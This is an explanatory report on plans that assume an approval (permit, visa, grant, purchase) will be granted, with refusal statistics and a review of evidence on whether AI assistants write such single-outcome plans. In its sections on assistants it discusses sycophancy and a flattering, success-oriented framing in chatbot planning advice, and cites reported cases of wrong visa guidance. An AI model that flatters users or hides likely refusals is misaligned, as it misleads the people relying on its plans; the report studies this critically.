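# Plans that treat a permit, visa, grant or purchase approval as certain

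## What it means for a plan to treat an approval as certain

Many plans contain an approval step, which succeeds only if an outside body says yes. A homeowner who wants an extension needs a permit, a scientist needs a grant before hiring anyone, and an employee who wants new equipment needs a signature from the purchasing office. This body, the approver, may be a consulate, a building department or an office in the planner's own organisation, since "outside" means only that the planner does not control the answer.

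A plan treats an approval as certain when it includes a step such as "get the permit" and every later step depends on having the permit. This is called a single-outcome plan because it covers only what happens if the approval is granted. A branching plan includes next steps for each outcome that matters. AI assistants can write either kind when people ask for help with a house move or a research project.

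### The five outcomes

An application can have five outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, a request for more information, refusal, and no decision by the date the plan depends on.

An application is granted when the person with authority to decide approves what the applicant asked for. Applicants can easily mistake an earlier, encouraging signal for that approval. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a Program Officer may recommend a proposal for funding, but only a Grants and Agreements Officer can commit the money, and the 2023 edition of the agency's guide warns that a recommendation is not an approval. A later edition is now in force, and NSF (2026) expects to replace it in early 2027. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ask some grant applicants for extra papers after the scientific review, but NIH's *Just-in-Time Procedures* caution applicants not to read the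 request as a sign of even possible funding. An actual approval can also cover less than the plan needs. A US visa lets its holder travel to the border and ask to come in, but border officials may still refuse entry, as the State Department's *Exchange Visitor Visa* page explains.

Approval with conditions is a separate outcome because the conditions may change what the applicant can do. Under section 70 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990*, an English planning authority may grant permission unconditionally, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. Section 78 lets applicants appeal against a conditional grant as well as a refusal, which implies that conditions can harm them. Funders can similarly approve a project with a smaller budget than the applicant proposed. When talks with NSF cut a proposed budget by 10% or more, the applicant has to shrink the project to match.

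A request for more information means the approver will not decide in the applicant's favour without further evidence. US immigration law has a formal version, the Request for Evidence (RFE). Consulates have a more confusing version, a refusal under section 221(g) of the immigration statute. According to the US State Department's *Visa Denials* page, an officer issues this refusal when the file does not yet show that the applicant qualifies. The letter states that the application has been denied, but if papers are missing it also lists them, and the applicant has a year to send them without reapplying or paying again. The same section covers cases that need "administrative processing", meaning further government checks, where the applicant may only be able to wait. The State Department's *Administrative Processing Information* confirms that an officer can later reverse either kind of 221(g)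 refusal. A plan should therefore sort outcomes by what the applicant can do next rather than by what the letter calls the decision.

Immigration applicants in the United States can't count on being asked for missing evidence before they are refused. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides immigration applications inside the country, changed its policy in August 2026. Under its *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026), an officer who finds required initial evidence missing may ask for it or deny the application without asking.

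A refusal closes the application. After some refusals, the applicant can try again. A traveller refused a visa for not showing strong enough ties to home cannot appeal, but may apply again with a new form, fee and interview. However, a finding that the applicant lied about a material fact makes that person permanently ineligible unless the government grants a waiver. Funders also return some proposals without reviewing them. NSF's *Non-Award Decisions and Transactions* lists a missed deadline, a missing section and an unrevised copy of a declined proposal among the grounds. As with a refusal, the applicant then has no award and no open application, and the remaining option is resubmission, which means sending a new or corrected application.

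The date in "no decision by the date needed" is the applicant's, and the approver may not know it. If a permit arrives three weeks after building work had to begin, the building department has approved the work but the plan has still failed. Approvers have deadlines too, and the legal consequences of missing them vary widely from place to place. English authorities have 13 weeks to decide applications for major developments and 8 weeks for most others. After that, the applicant may appeal as if the application had been refused, which the government guidance *Determining a planning application* calls a "deemed refusal". Under the EU's Services Directive, by contrast, a service business that gets no answer in time has its authorisation, unless the country can justify another arrangement in the public interest.

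One application can pass through several of these outcomes. A request for more information may lead to a grant, a refusal, or a delay past the date.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A plan can go wrong over an approval by leaving it out, allowing too little time for it, or assuming it will be granted. Suppose a plan to convert a storeroom goes straight from drawings to demolition. The permit is missing, and the writer can fix this by adding a line. If the plan allows one week for a permit that takes eight, the writer can fix it by moving a date. But suppose the plan reads "apply for the permit in March, allow twelve weeks, start work in June". It includes the permit and allows plenty of time, but it has no steps to follow if the application is refused in May. The writer needs to add those steps, because allowing more time would not fix the problem.

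The rest of this report covers only the assumption that the answer will be yes. It includes the time a decision takes only where that changes the outcome, such as when the date passes without an answer.

The assumption is also the hardest of the three faults to spot. A reader can catch a missing permit with a checklist and a short allowance by looking up processing times, but a line that reads "get the permit" looks complete. Planners outside AI have worked on this problem for decades. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, and calls it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The report notes that organisations rarely write such assumptions down. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name mentions a corporation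 that has planned on a favourable ruling from its regulator. The corporation's plan has an approval step but covers only what happens if the regulator says yes.

### A laboratory due to open on 1 September

Suppose an American university wants to open a new laboratory on 1 September. It needs a research grant to pay for a large instrument, approval from its purchasing office to buy the instrument, a visa for a researcher coming from abroad to run it, and a building permit for the room. The plan below is an invented example, not the output of any AI model.

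1. By February, secure the research grant.
2. By April, get the building permit and fit out the room.
3. By May, get purchase approval and order the instrument.
4. By July, obtain the researcher's visa and book travel, ready to open on 1 September.

Even if the order is sensible and the dates are realistic, so that the plan avoids the other two faults, it still doesn't cover what to do if an approval is refused. If the funder declines the grant, the head of the laboratory cannot tell from the plan whether to carry on with the permit, look for other money or give up the date. If the city refuses the permit, nobody knows whether another room would do, or whether to order an instrument with nowhere to put it. If the purchasing office refuses the purchase, the team doesn't know whether it could manage with a cheaper model or borrow time on someone else's instrument. The visa leaves the least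 room for error because it comes last, when the university has already spent money on everything else. Yet the plan omits whether the laboratory can open without the researcher, and whether a colleague could run the instrument until a second application succeeds.

A letter under section 221(g) would be worse than a plain refusal in one respect, because the researcher might mistake it for a final denial. Washington University in St. Louis warns its visiting scholars that working in a sensitive research field can lead to their application being sent to Washington, D.C., for review, and that the notice they then receive mentions a refusal even though it is not a final denial. A researcher relying only on line 4 might withdraw from the post when they should have sent in a document and waited.

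How much harm a refusal does depends on what people have done in the meantime. A commitment is a step that is expensive or impossible to undo, such as signing a lease or leaving a job. Approvers are often blunt about the risk of committing too early. The State Department tells exchange visitors that a visa is not guaranteed and that they should not buy tickets until they have one. Under NSF's guide, applicants who spend or hire before the award notice do so at their "own risk". At UNT Health, a university health science centre in Texas, the researcher's department or school must cover the costs if the award does not come through, according to its *Advance/Late Spending* page. In the example, line 4 correctly puts the visa before the travel booking, but it leaves out the researcher's present job. A researcher who must give three months' notice would have to resign well before July.

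A fallback path is the set of steps to take if the approver refuses or has not answered by a set date. For the purchase, it might be to book hours on another department's instrument for the autumn. Dewar calls preparing such a path a hedging action, which is something done now in case an assumption fails later. His example is asking a neighbour in advance whether you may borrow a car. The other department may well agree in March but have no free hours left by August, so a fallback path that nobody has prepared may no longer exist when the refusal arrives. A plan reaches a dead end when no path to its goal is left. If the researcher has resigned, the visa is refused and nobody else can run the instrument, opening on 1 September is no longer possible, though opening in January may still be.

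### Putting a number on yes

The base rate is the share of comparable applications that end in a given outcome. The applications must be comparable because refusal rates differ widely between approvers and between types of application. Even for a single approver, people often confuse two approval rates. The first-round approval rate is the share of applications approved on the first submission, with no request for more information and no resubmission. The final approval rate is the share eventually approved, including those approved after further rounds.

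Suppose that, of 100 applications, an approver grants 60 at once, grants another 25 after a request or a resubmission, and never grants the other 15. The first-round approval rate is 60% and the final rate is 85%. A university with no deadline could plan on about 85%. One that must open on 1 September needs the share approved by the date its plan needs an answer, which will usually be between 60% and 85%. The State Department says it approves the "vast majority" of visa applications but does not specify which rate it means, so its statement is of limited use to a planner with a deadline.

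A plan that needs several approvals can also be risky even when each one is likely. Suppose each of the laboratory's four approvals has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have come through. The chance of getting all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the plan would fail about one time in three.

### When one line is enough

Plans would become unreadable if every approval step needed branches, and some approvals are little more than formalities. For example, NSF lets applicants replace a file in a submitted proposal. If the programme has a fixed deadline, the system automatically accepts any such request until that date, so a plan can reasonably list "Upload the corrected budget" with only one outcome.

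Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could plausibly overturn it. The assumption that NSF will accept the new file may well be load-bearing, since a wrong budget could make the proposal fail, but it is not vulnerable before the deadline. Planning for only one outcome is a fault only when the assumed approval is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Otherwise, leaving out the other outcomes just makes the plan shorter.

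Once the deadline has passed, a Program Officer must agree to the replacement, and applicants may request one only to fix technical problems such as bad formatting. Correcting a budget figure changes the content, so it no longer qualifies. A plan that still includes this correction now depends on a request that is likely to be refused.

Similar care is needed where the rules treat an authority's silence as approval. The Services Directive does this for businesses, which largely removes one of the five outcomes, that the authority never replies. The authority can still refuse within its time limit, which starts only once the business has submitted all its documents. An incomplete application could therefore wait for months without being authorised.

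In the laboratory plan, the purchase approval is the step most likely to need only a single line. If the purchasing office signs every order that is funded and meets the university's rules, "get purchase approval" can stay as it is once the laboratory has the grant. Until the award notice arrives, the purchase approval is no more certain than the grant.

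## Whether assistants treat approvals as certain

No published study appears to have collected plans written by AI assistants and counted how many give a next step for a refused permit, visa or grant, so nobody can say how often assistants plan only for approval. The existing evidence is indirect. Lawyers have read chatbot answers to people in legal trouble, travellers have complained about visa advice, and researchers have asked models for odds and compared model scores with real decisions. One result that looks directly relevant, that most models are optimistic, rests on a measure that cannot detect optimism.

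### What lawyers found in chatbot answers

The closest thing to a direct test is *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), which put requests for legal help to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. The study drew on 65 court cases about people accused of practising law without a licence. It rewrote each client's troubles as a first-person message, followed by requests for the kind of help at issue in court. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

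To judge quality, the researchers had four attorneys read ten conversations each. The immigration attorney looked at answers about adjustment of status, the US procedure for becoming a permanent resident without leaving the country. Two models had listed forms and documents to send. The attorney thought the lists were too short for a complete application, so the government might reject the application as incomplete, or accept it for processing and later deny it. The foreclosure attorney, who helps people about to lose their homes over unpaid loans, complained that the chatbots went straight to fighting the lender in court, without offering other options or weighing the odds that a defence would succeed. A court's decision to accept a defence is a form of approval, and this advice plans only for the case where the court grants it.

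The audit also found that models referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81% of responses. Such a referral at least implies that something could go wrong. But the rate fell between the first and second request for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. This drop matters because people usually work out a plan over several messages.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The reviewers were attorneys assessing a competitor to their own services. They read 40 conversations, drawn from two court cases in each field, and answered open questions about quality. Nobody asked them to note whether an answer mentioned refusal. One of the two models with inadequate document lists was a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which few people would use for a visa today.

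### What the planning tests leave out

Travel benchmarks seem relevant because itineraries often depend on visas. *TREK* (2026) scores AI agents on trip planning, and its best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks. The model avoided invented facts on 94.9% of tasks and wrote a physically executable plan on 86.3%, but met all of the traveller's needs on only 50.7%. None of these scores separately measures whether the plan accounts for permission to enter a country, though the traveller's "implicit needs" could include a visa. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) counts a group's travel plan as valid only if it passes nine automatic checks, which mostly concern transport, hotels and timing, including whether an attraction is open when the group arrives.

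Benchmark designers probably choose such checks because opening hours are fixed facts, so a program can mark the plan right or wrong. With a visa, the consulate hasn't yet decided when the assistant writes the plan. The designers would need a different kind of test, one that checks whether the plan covers both approval and refusal.

*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) includes visa questions. Its grader compares answers with current government pages and marks them correct, partial or wrong. An answer that says someone can enter without a visa when they need one is marked wrong, so the grading catches answers that leave out a required approval. But an answer could still get full marks if it stated the visa requirement accurately and never mentioned that the consulate might refuse.

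### Left out or assumed: the reported cases

In the best-known story of AI visa advice gone wrong, ChatGPT left out a requirement. *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, by Ata for Gulf News, reports that the influencer Mery Caldass asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico and was told she did not. That was true, but Spanish visitors do need an ESTA, an online travel authorisation, and the couple could not board without one. *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa*, on the travel blog View from the Wing, points out that Caldass posted video from a concert in Puerto Rico the following day, and infers that she had applied, received the authorisation and flown. If so, she was approved as soon as she applied. Including the ESTA application in her plan would have saved the wasted trip to the airport, and a fallback in case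 of refusal would not have helped.

*iVisa warns travellers over AI visa advice after border snag* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a chatbot told Rita Santos she could get a visa on arrival at a remote crossing on the Vietnam–Cambodia border. Officials there would not issue one to someone of her nationality. Her plan included the visa but assumed she would get it, and she learned otherwise at a place where she had few alternatives. She urgently had to find an agency to help her. The story comes from iVisa, a company that sells help with visa applications and gains when travellers distrust chatbots.

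The University of Oxford's *ChatGPT / Copilot and other AI tools are not appropriate sources*, a notice from its staff immigration team, describes two more cases. AI tools wrongly told one person that a funder was on the endorsed list for the UK's Global Talent visa, and another that their job was on the shortage occupation list. The Canadian immigration news site CIC News found a similar problem when it tested a chatbot for *We asked AI 10 immigration questions* (2025). The chatbot replied that people could currently apply to the Home Care Worker Immigration Pilots, which had opened on 31 March, but warned that some application caps might already be full. CIC News marked the answer as out of date.

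In each of these four cases, the assistant assumed approval and got a fact wrong about who qualified or what was open. Correcting that fact would improve the plan even without adding a fallback. None of the reports describes a case where the only fault was treating approval as certain: the advice was accurate and the applicant qualified, but the approver refused and the plan had no next step. Such cases may be rare. They may also never reach a newspaper, because the applicant blames the consulate rather than the chatbot.

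### Do models overrate the chance of success?

An assistant that expected every application to succeed would have little reason to plan for a refusal. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tests for that kind of expectation with 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six domains such as business, health habits and academic life. In one, a student who has attended most classes prepares for a final exam. The researchers asked 16 models from eight providers how likely the student was to pass and, separately, how likely the student was not to pass. Each model answered every question five to ten times.

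The two answers ought to add up to 100. The benchmark's score, called Skew, measures the gap:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The researchers call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had optimistic scores, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had pessimistic scores.

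The trouble shows up as soon as one removes the brackets:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the success and failure probabilities doesn't change the Skew score. A positive Skew therefore means that the two answers add up to more than 100, but it doesn't show which one is too high. In a sample response to the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. That pair scores −8, which counts as pessimistic under the paper's labels even though the model rated passing far more likely than failing. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would score −15 and also count as pessimistic.

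The paper gives average answers from a smaller pilot run for six of the models. The last column of the table below rescales each pair of answers to add up to 100, to show how a model's answer for success compares with its answer for failure.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Label | Success after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic | 51% |
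| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic | 47% |

Three of the five models labelled "optimistic" rated failure as more likely than success on average. Haiku and Sonnet have opposite labels, but after rescaling both put success at 47%. Cho and Koshiyama partly concede the point, writing that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation rather than directional optimism", because the model rates both outcomes above 50. The same is true of GPT-5.4, which rates failure slightly higher than success. The rescaled scores can't establish optimism either, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such students really pass, so there is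 no way to tell whether 47% is too high or too low.

One finding that survives is that the answers are incoherent when the model has to supply the odds itself. GPT-5.4 gives about 54% on average when asked the chance of success, but about 56% when asked the chance of failure, which implies a 44% chance of success. A planner could get either estimate depending on how they phrased the question. The gap is smaller in the academic scenarios, at +6.3 for GPT-5.4 and −0.7 for Haiku. These scenarios include graduate admissions, scholarships and journal submissions, so they come closest to real approval steps.

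The incoherence disappears when the scenario contains a base rate. On 15 control items, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated the stated figure and gave the matching figure for failure. This is an easy test, because the model only has to read a number and subtract it from 100. It doesn't show that a model would use the 25% when writing a plan and include what to do in the other 75% of cases. But it suggests that a user who knows the base rate should put it in the request.

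A general warning helps much less. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend towards optimism and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They tried this on one model only. Changing one sentence of background had a far larger effect. A favourable detail instead of an unfavourable one, such as loyal customers instead of rising costs, raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Sonnet's by 25.8. An applicant who describes their case warmly may get a much higher number than one who mentions its weak spot, and both numbers may be unrelated to the approver.

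### Model scores and real decisions

Testing whether models overrate applications requires comparing the models' ratings with approvers' decisions. Researchers have done this for conference papers, where thousands of decisions are public, and for grant applications, using reviewers' scores. Nobody seems to have done it for visas or building permits.

In an early study cited by *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), ChatGPT recommended acceptance in 1,243 of 1,558 paper evaluations, or 79.8%. Newer models are better at telling strong papers from weak ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three models 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that had rejected 100 of them. All three models rated the accepted papers higher as a group than the rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6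 gave the rejected papers a median score of 4 out of 10, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a median of 6, and scored 16 of them an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave lower scores than the human reviewers to the best papers, which were chosen for talks.

These are ratings, but a planner needs a probability. *Style over Substance?* (2026) derived probabilities from models' scores for 504 papers from the same conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.71, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers used some of the real decisions to estimate the chance of acceptance each score implied, then tested those estimates on the remaining papers. The estimates for all three models in the study beat a forecast that gave every paper the same chance, so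 the scores contained some information about which papers would be accepted. But the estimates also relied on past decisions, which an assistant advising a single applicant may not have.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 2,267 grant applications to two UK research councils. The models' average scores were almost always higher than the reviewers'. In one social science call, reviewers averaged 4.09 on a six-point scale and the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.86. The model's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.25 against the reviewers' 0.83, so strong and weak proposals got similar, favourable scores. An applicant who asks such a model whether a proposal is good will probably be told that it is, and will learn little from the answer.

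Two facts qualify this result. The models were given only two sections of each application, and they were small or medium-sized because the funder required the researchers to work inside a sealed computer system. Human reviewers also disagree a great deal. The correlation between two reviewers' scores averaged 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the best model and a single reviewer. Much of the uncertainty about a grant comes from the reviewers, so a better model would not remove it.

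The comparisons don't show that assistants generally expect approval, since only some of the models were generous. But all of them were judging finished work, and a person asking for a plan usually hasn't written the application yet. A model could give a sensible probability of approval when asked and still write "secure the grant" as the first line of a plan.

### Why the refusal might go missing

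The most mundane explanation is that assistants give a list of steps because people ask for one. Researchers often define plans this way too. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard definition in which a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when carried out from the starting point. This definition leaves no room for a refusal and excludes any plan with branches. A model that has learned the ordinary meaning of "give me a step-by-step plan" will likewise tend to produce a single line of steps.

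The lawyers' comments fit this account. When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 suggested ways to do it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about the homeowner's finances and whether a delay would help. Escher and colleagues describe the models as accepting the user's framing of the problem.

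*Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (Wang and Liu, 2025) comes closest to studying the outcomes that plans leave out. The researchers watched 14 people use ChatGPT to plan long-term tasks and interviewed them about it. One diagram shows the plan ChatGPT made for a participant as a single line. The researchers added branches for other results or possible failure, which were hidden from the participant. Wang and Liu think ChatGPT's encouraging tone and "success-oriented framing" made people overconfident. They recommend that such tools point out common ways to fail and suggest contingency plans.

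Their study can't show that tone is the cause, however, because the researchers supplied many of the requests. They offered participants templates such as "can you provide me with a [step-by-step/weekly] plan", and 11 of the 14 participants used a template for at least some of their messages. No template asked what might go wrong, and the study made no comparison with a request that did. Participants planned things such as a birthday party, a weight-loss programme and a trip to Yellowstone, and none of the 14 topics centred on an application that somebody else would decide. The study describes a single-outcome plan well, including how it feels to receive one, but it has no data on permits or visas.

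#### Plans that people like

Training could push in the same direction. Companies tune assistants partly on people's choices between two answers, on the theory that people choose what helps them. Balepur and colleagues tested this theory with an interface called Planorama. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Users picked the plan they thought would help more. The interface then gave them one of the two at random, and they had three minutes to work through it step by step with a calculator or a search tool. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each user's skill.

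People were poor judges of which plan was more helpful. The plan they preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to tune assistants, picked the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. People tended to prefer shorter plans, though these were no more helpful. The researchers read the 129 cases in which users had preferred the worse plan and concluded that people often missed unexpected flaws.

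Planorama shows that a popular plan may not be a useful one, but it did not test whether training on votes removes fallback paths from plans that depend on approvals. This could happen if voters reward brevity, because a branching plan is longer than a single-outcome plan and a missing branch is easy to overlook. No step in the study's maths problems needs anyone's permission, and a branch would probably have slowed users down, making the plan less helpful by the study's own standard. People who vote on a visa plan are in a worse position to judge its usefulness, because they would have to wait months to discover whether a missing branch mattered.

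#### Knowledge that goes out of date

The Oxford and CIC News cases suggest a simpler cause, that the assistant has its facts wrong. Immigration rules change often, and a model learns them from text written up to a certain date. For *ImmigrationQA*, Shportun (2026) built a set of 17,058 questions and answers about US immigration, just under half of them from official sources, and marked 7,640 of the 16,065 training examples (47.6%) as time-sensitive.

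That figure shows roughly how much immigration knowledge might change, not how much has expired. Shportun's software marked an answer as time-sensitive whenever it contained a year, a fee, a form number or a citation of a regulation. The rule therefore marks some facts that are unlikely ever to change, such as 15 October 1978 as the official end of the Vietnam hostilities. It can also miss real changes, such as the August 2026 policy that lets US officers deny an application without first asking for missing evidence. An answer about that policy could easily contain no year, fee or form number.

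Tests on the dataset suggest that models are unreliable on procedure when they can't look anything up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 24.8% of 101 sampled questions fully correctly. This figure needs some caution because the same model wrote the reference answers from the source documents and marked the responses.

In one wrong answer, a small model that Shportun had trained on the dataset treated meeting a requirement as the same thing as getting the approval. Asked what an immigration officer should do once an applicant for a waiver has shown extreme hardship, it replied, "The officer should approve the application." The reference answer is that the officer must then weigh all the circumstances and decide whether to approve or deny. This is a single reply from a model with three billion parameters, tuned on very short answers, so it is no guide to what leading assistants do. It does show that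 a model can know the requirement without knowing that someone still has to decide.

Outdated information can explain why an assistant wrongly answers yes, but not why its plan doesn't cover a refusal. Even an assistant that knew today's rules perfectly would not know what the consulate will decide.

#### Flattery, or a weakness in planning

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, could explain why an assistant would treat an approval as certain, since few people want to read that their visa might be refused. One of Wang and Liu's participants complained of ChatGPT, "If it didn't compliment people so much, it would be more believable." Wang and Liu also connect flattering replies with hidden setbacks, but this is their interpretation of 14 interviews, and they didn't vary how much the assistant flattered anyone.

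Cho and Koshiyama believe they have ruled out sycophancy, at least for probabilities. When they changed the scenarios from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend", the estimates moved by less than two points. This is weak evidence because the user doesn't say what they are hoping for in any of the versions. The standard instructions also told the models to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad, which removes much of the opportunity to please the user. A model could pass this test and still write an overly optimistic plan for someone who says they are moving to Lisbon.

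Tasks with no user to please provide better evidence that sycophancy is not the full explanation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on formal planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can be taken, and the models' most frequent mistake was to ignore them. Agents that could check the current state before acting didn't, and tried actions that were dangerous or impossible. They also seldom recognised unsolvable problems, even though the researchers had warned them that some might be unsolvable.

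Not every model has this weakness. On the travel tasks in *TREK*, GPT-5.6 correctly declined 97.0% of the impossible requests, so a strong model can detect that a goal is out of reach, at least in a familiar setting. Ignoring a precondition is also closer to leaving out a permit than to assuming that the city will grant it, and a model that always included the permit could still treat every approval as certain.

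Current evidence suggests that when plans don't say what to do if approval doesn't come, the most likely main cause is the wording of the request, and that wrong or outdated facts caused the cases reported in the press. The wording explanation needs no special assumption about what models are trying to do, and it fits the lawyers' comments and the templates in the ChatGPT study. Sycophancy and preference training may well contribute, but nobody has measured how much.

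Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply by asking several assistants to plan the laboratory with its four approvals and counting the plans that give a next step for a refusal. One version of the request would just ask for steps, and another would add that the user is thrilled about the move and sure it will work out. If the enthusiastic version produced fewer such plans, sycophancy would be part of the cause. A third version could add the sentence "Include what to do if any approval is refused". If nearly all of those plans had sound fallback paths, the assistants would have been able to write them in the other versions too, and users could get them by asking.

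## How often applications are refused

Official refusal rates range from about 2% for one kind of US work visa to more than 90% for one European research grant. The step "get the approval" looks the same in a plan whatever the refusal rate, so a planner has to look it up. Approvers also calculate these rates differently, and some methods make approval look more likely than it is.

### Research grants

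In the laboratory plan, the grant is the approval most likely to be refused. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, NIH funded 13.0% of the research project grant applications it reviewed. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports a rate of 18.5% for 2024 and 21.3% for 2023. The rate fell in 2025 even though the budget for these grants rose by 3%. NIH made 8,161 new awards, down from 10,265, probably in part because it paid for more projects in full at the start, and applications rose from 55,418 to 62,592. If NIH had made as many awards as in 2024, the extra applications alone would have lowered the rate to 16.4%.

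In the same year NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, a rate of 19%.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, is stricter. It received 4,807 proposals for its latest Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, and funded 421 of them, or 8.8% (ERC, 2026). The rate in the previous call was 12.2%, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. Applicants could have predicted much of this fall more than ten months before the results. Two days after the deadline, *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (ERC, 2025) reported that applications had risen by 22.4% and that the council had set aside €705 million. The previous call had produced about 480 grants, and the same number of grants for 4,807 applications would mean a success rate of 10%.

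### Building work and purchases

English planning authorities approve most of the applications they decide. The government's *Planning applications in England* (2026) reports that they made 68,400 decisions between January and March 2026 and granted 59,400 (87%) of the applications. About half of the decisions were on householders' own projects. The approval rate for housing developments was 76%. Authorities in London granted 81% of applications, and those in the South West granted 90%. Rates varied more between individual authorities, ranging from 60% to 100% for major developments, excluding outliers.

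These figures don't apply to the American laboratory, because English planning permission decides whether a development may go ahead at all, while a US building permit mainly concerns whether the construction drawings meet the building code. The city's record of permits for laboratory conversions would be a better guide, if it publishes one.

Purchase approval rates are the hardest to estimate. Public bodies publish the contracts they award, but there seem to be no official statistics on how many internal purchase requests they refuse. The laboratory could ask its purchasing office or count its own department's past orders. If the office approved all of the last 20, that record would still be too short to justify a rate of 100%. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to the count, which gives 21 out of 22, or about 95%.

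### Visas

The US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* lists visitor visa refusal rates by nationality. In fiscal 2025 the rate was 2% for the United Arab Emirates, 6% for Japan, 22% for India, 57% for Nigeria and 69% for Nepal, up from 49% for Nepal a year earlier.

Refusal rates also vary by type of visa. ICEF Monitor (2026), a trade publication for student recruiters, reports State Department data on student visas compiled by the recruitment company Shorelight. In 2025 consulates refused 9% of European applicants, 41% of Asian applicants and 64% of African applicants. At least 80% of student applicants from Benin were unsuccessful, compared with 65% of Benin's visitor-visa applicants.

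In the Schengen area, the group of European countries with a common short-stay visa, refusal rates vary widely by destination. Business Today's *Schengen nations with worst approval rates in 2025* (2026) reports European Commission figures for Indian nationals, who filed 1.15 million applications in 2025. About 15.8% of these did not lead to a visa, but for applications to Slovenia the figure was 46.1%. Travellers can't just pick a consulate with a lower refusal rate, because they generally have to apply to the one for their main destination.

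### Spread and drift in US immigration

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides the petitions that people need approved before they can get certain work visas or permanent residence. Three categories attract scientists. The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability". The EB-1A category offers permanent residence on a similarly worded standard. A national interest waiver also leads to permanent residence and removes the need for a job offer. The table shows the share of decided petitions that USCIS approved. The figures are USCIS data tabulated in *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) and, for October to December 2025, in *USCIS Releases First Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026*, also by Espinoza Jaen.

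| Decisions made in | O-1 | EB-1A | National interest waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 94.4% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 93.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 91.2% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 55.3% |

The underlying USCIS counts are consistent with these rates. For EB-1A, the National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High-Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026) lists 12,468 approvals and 6,165 denials in fiscal 2025, an approval rate of 66.9%. For the waiver, Beyond Border's *USCIS Releases Q1 FY2026 Case Processing Data* (2026) lists 2,380 approvals and 3,206 denials from October to December 2025, an approval rate of 42.6%.

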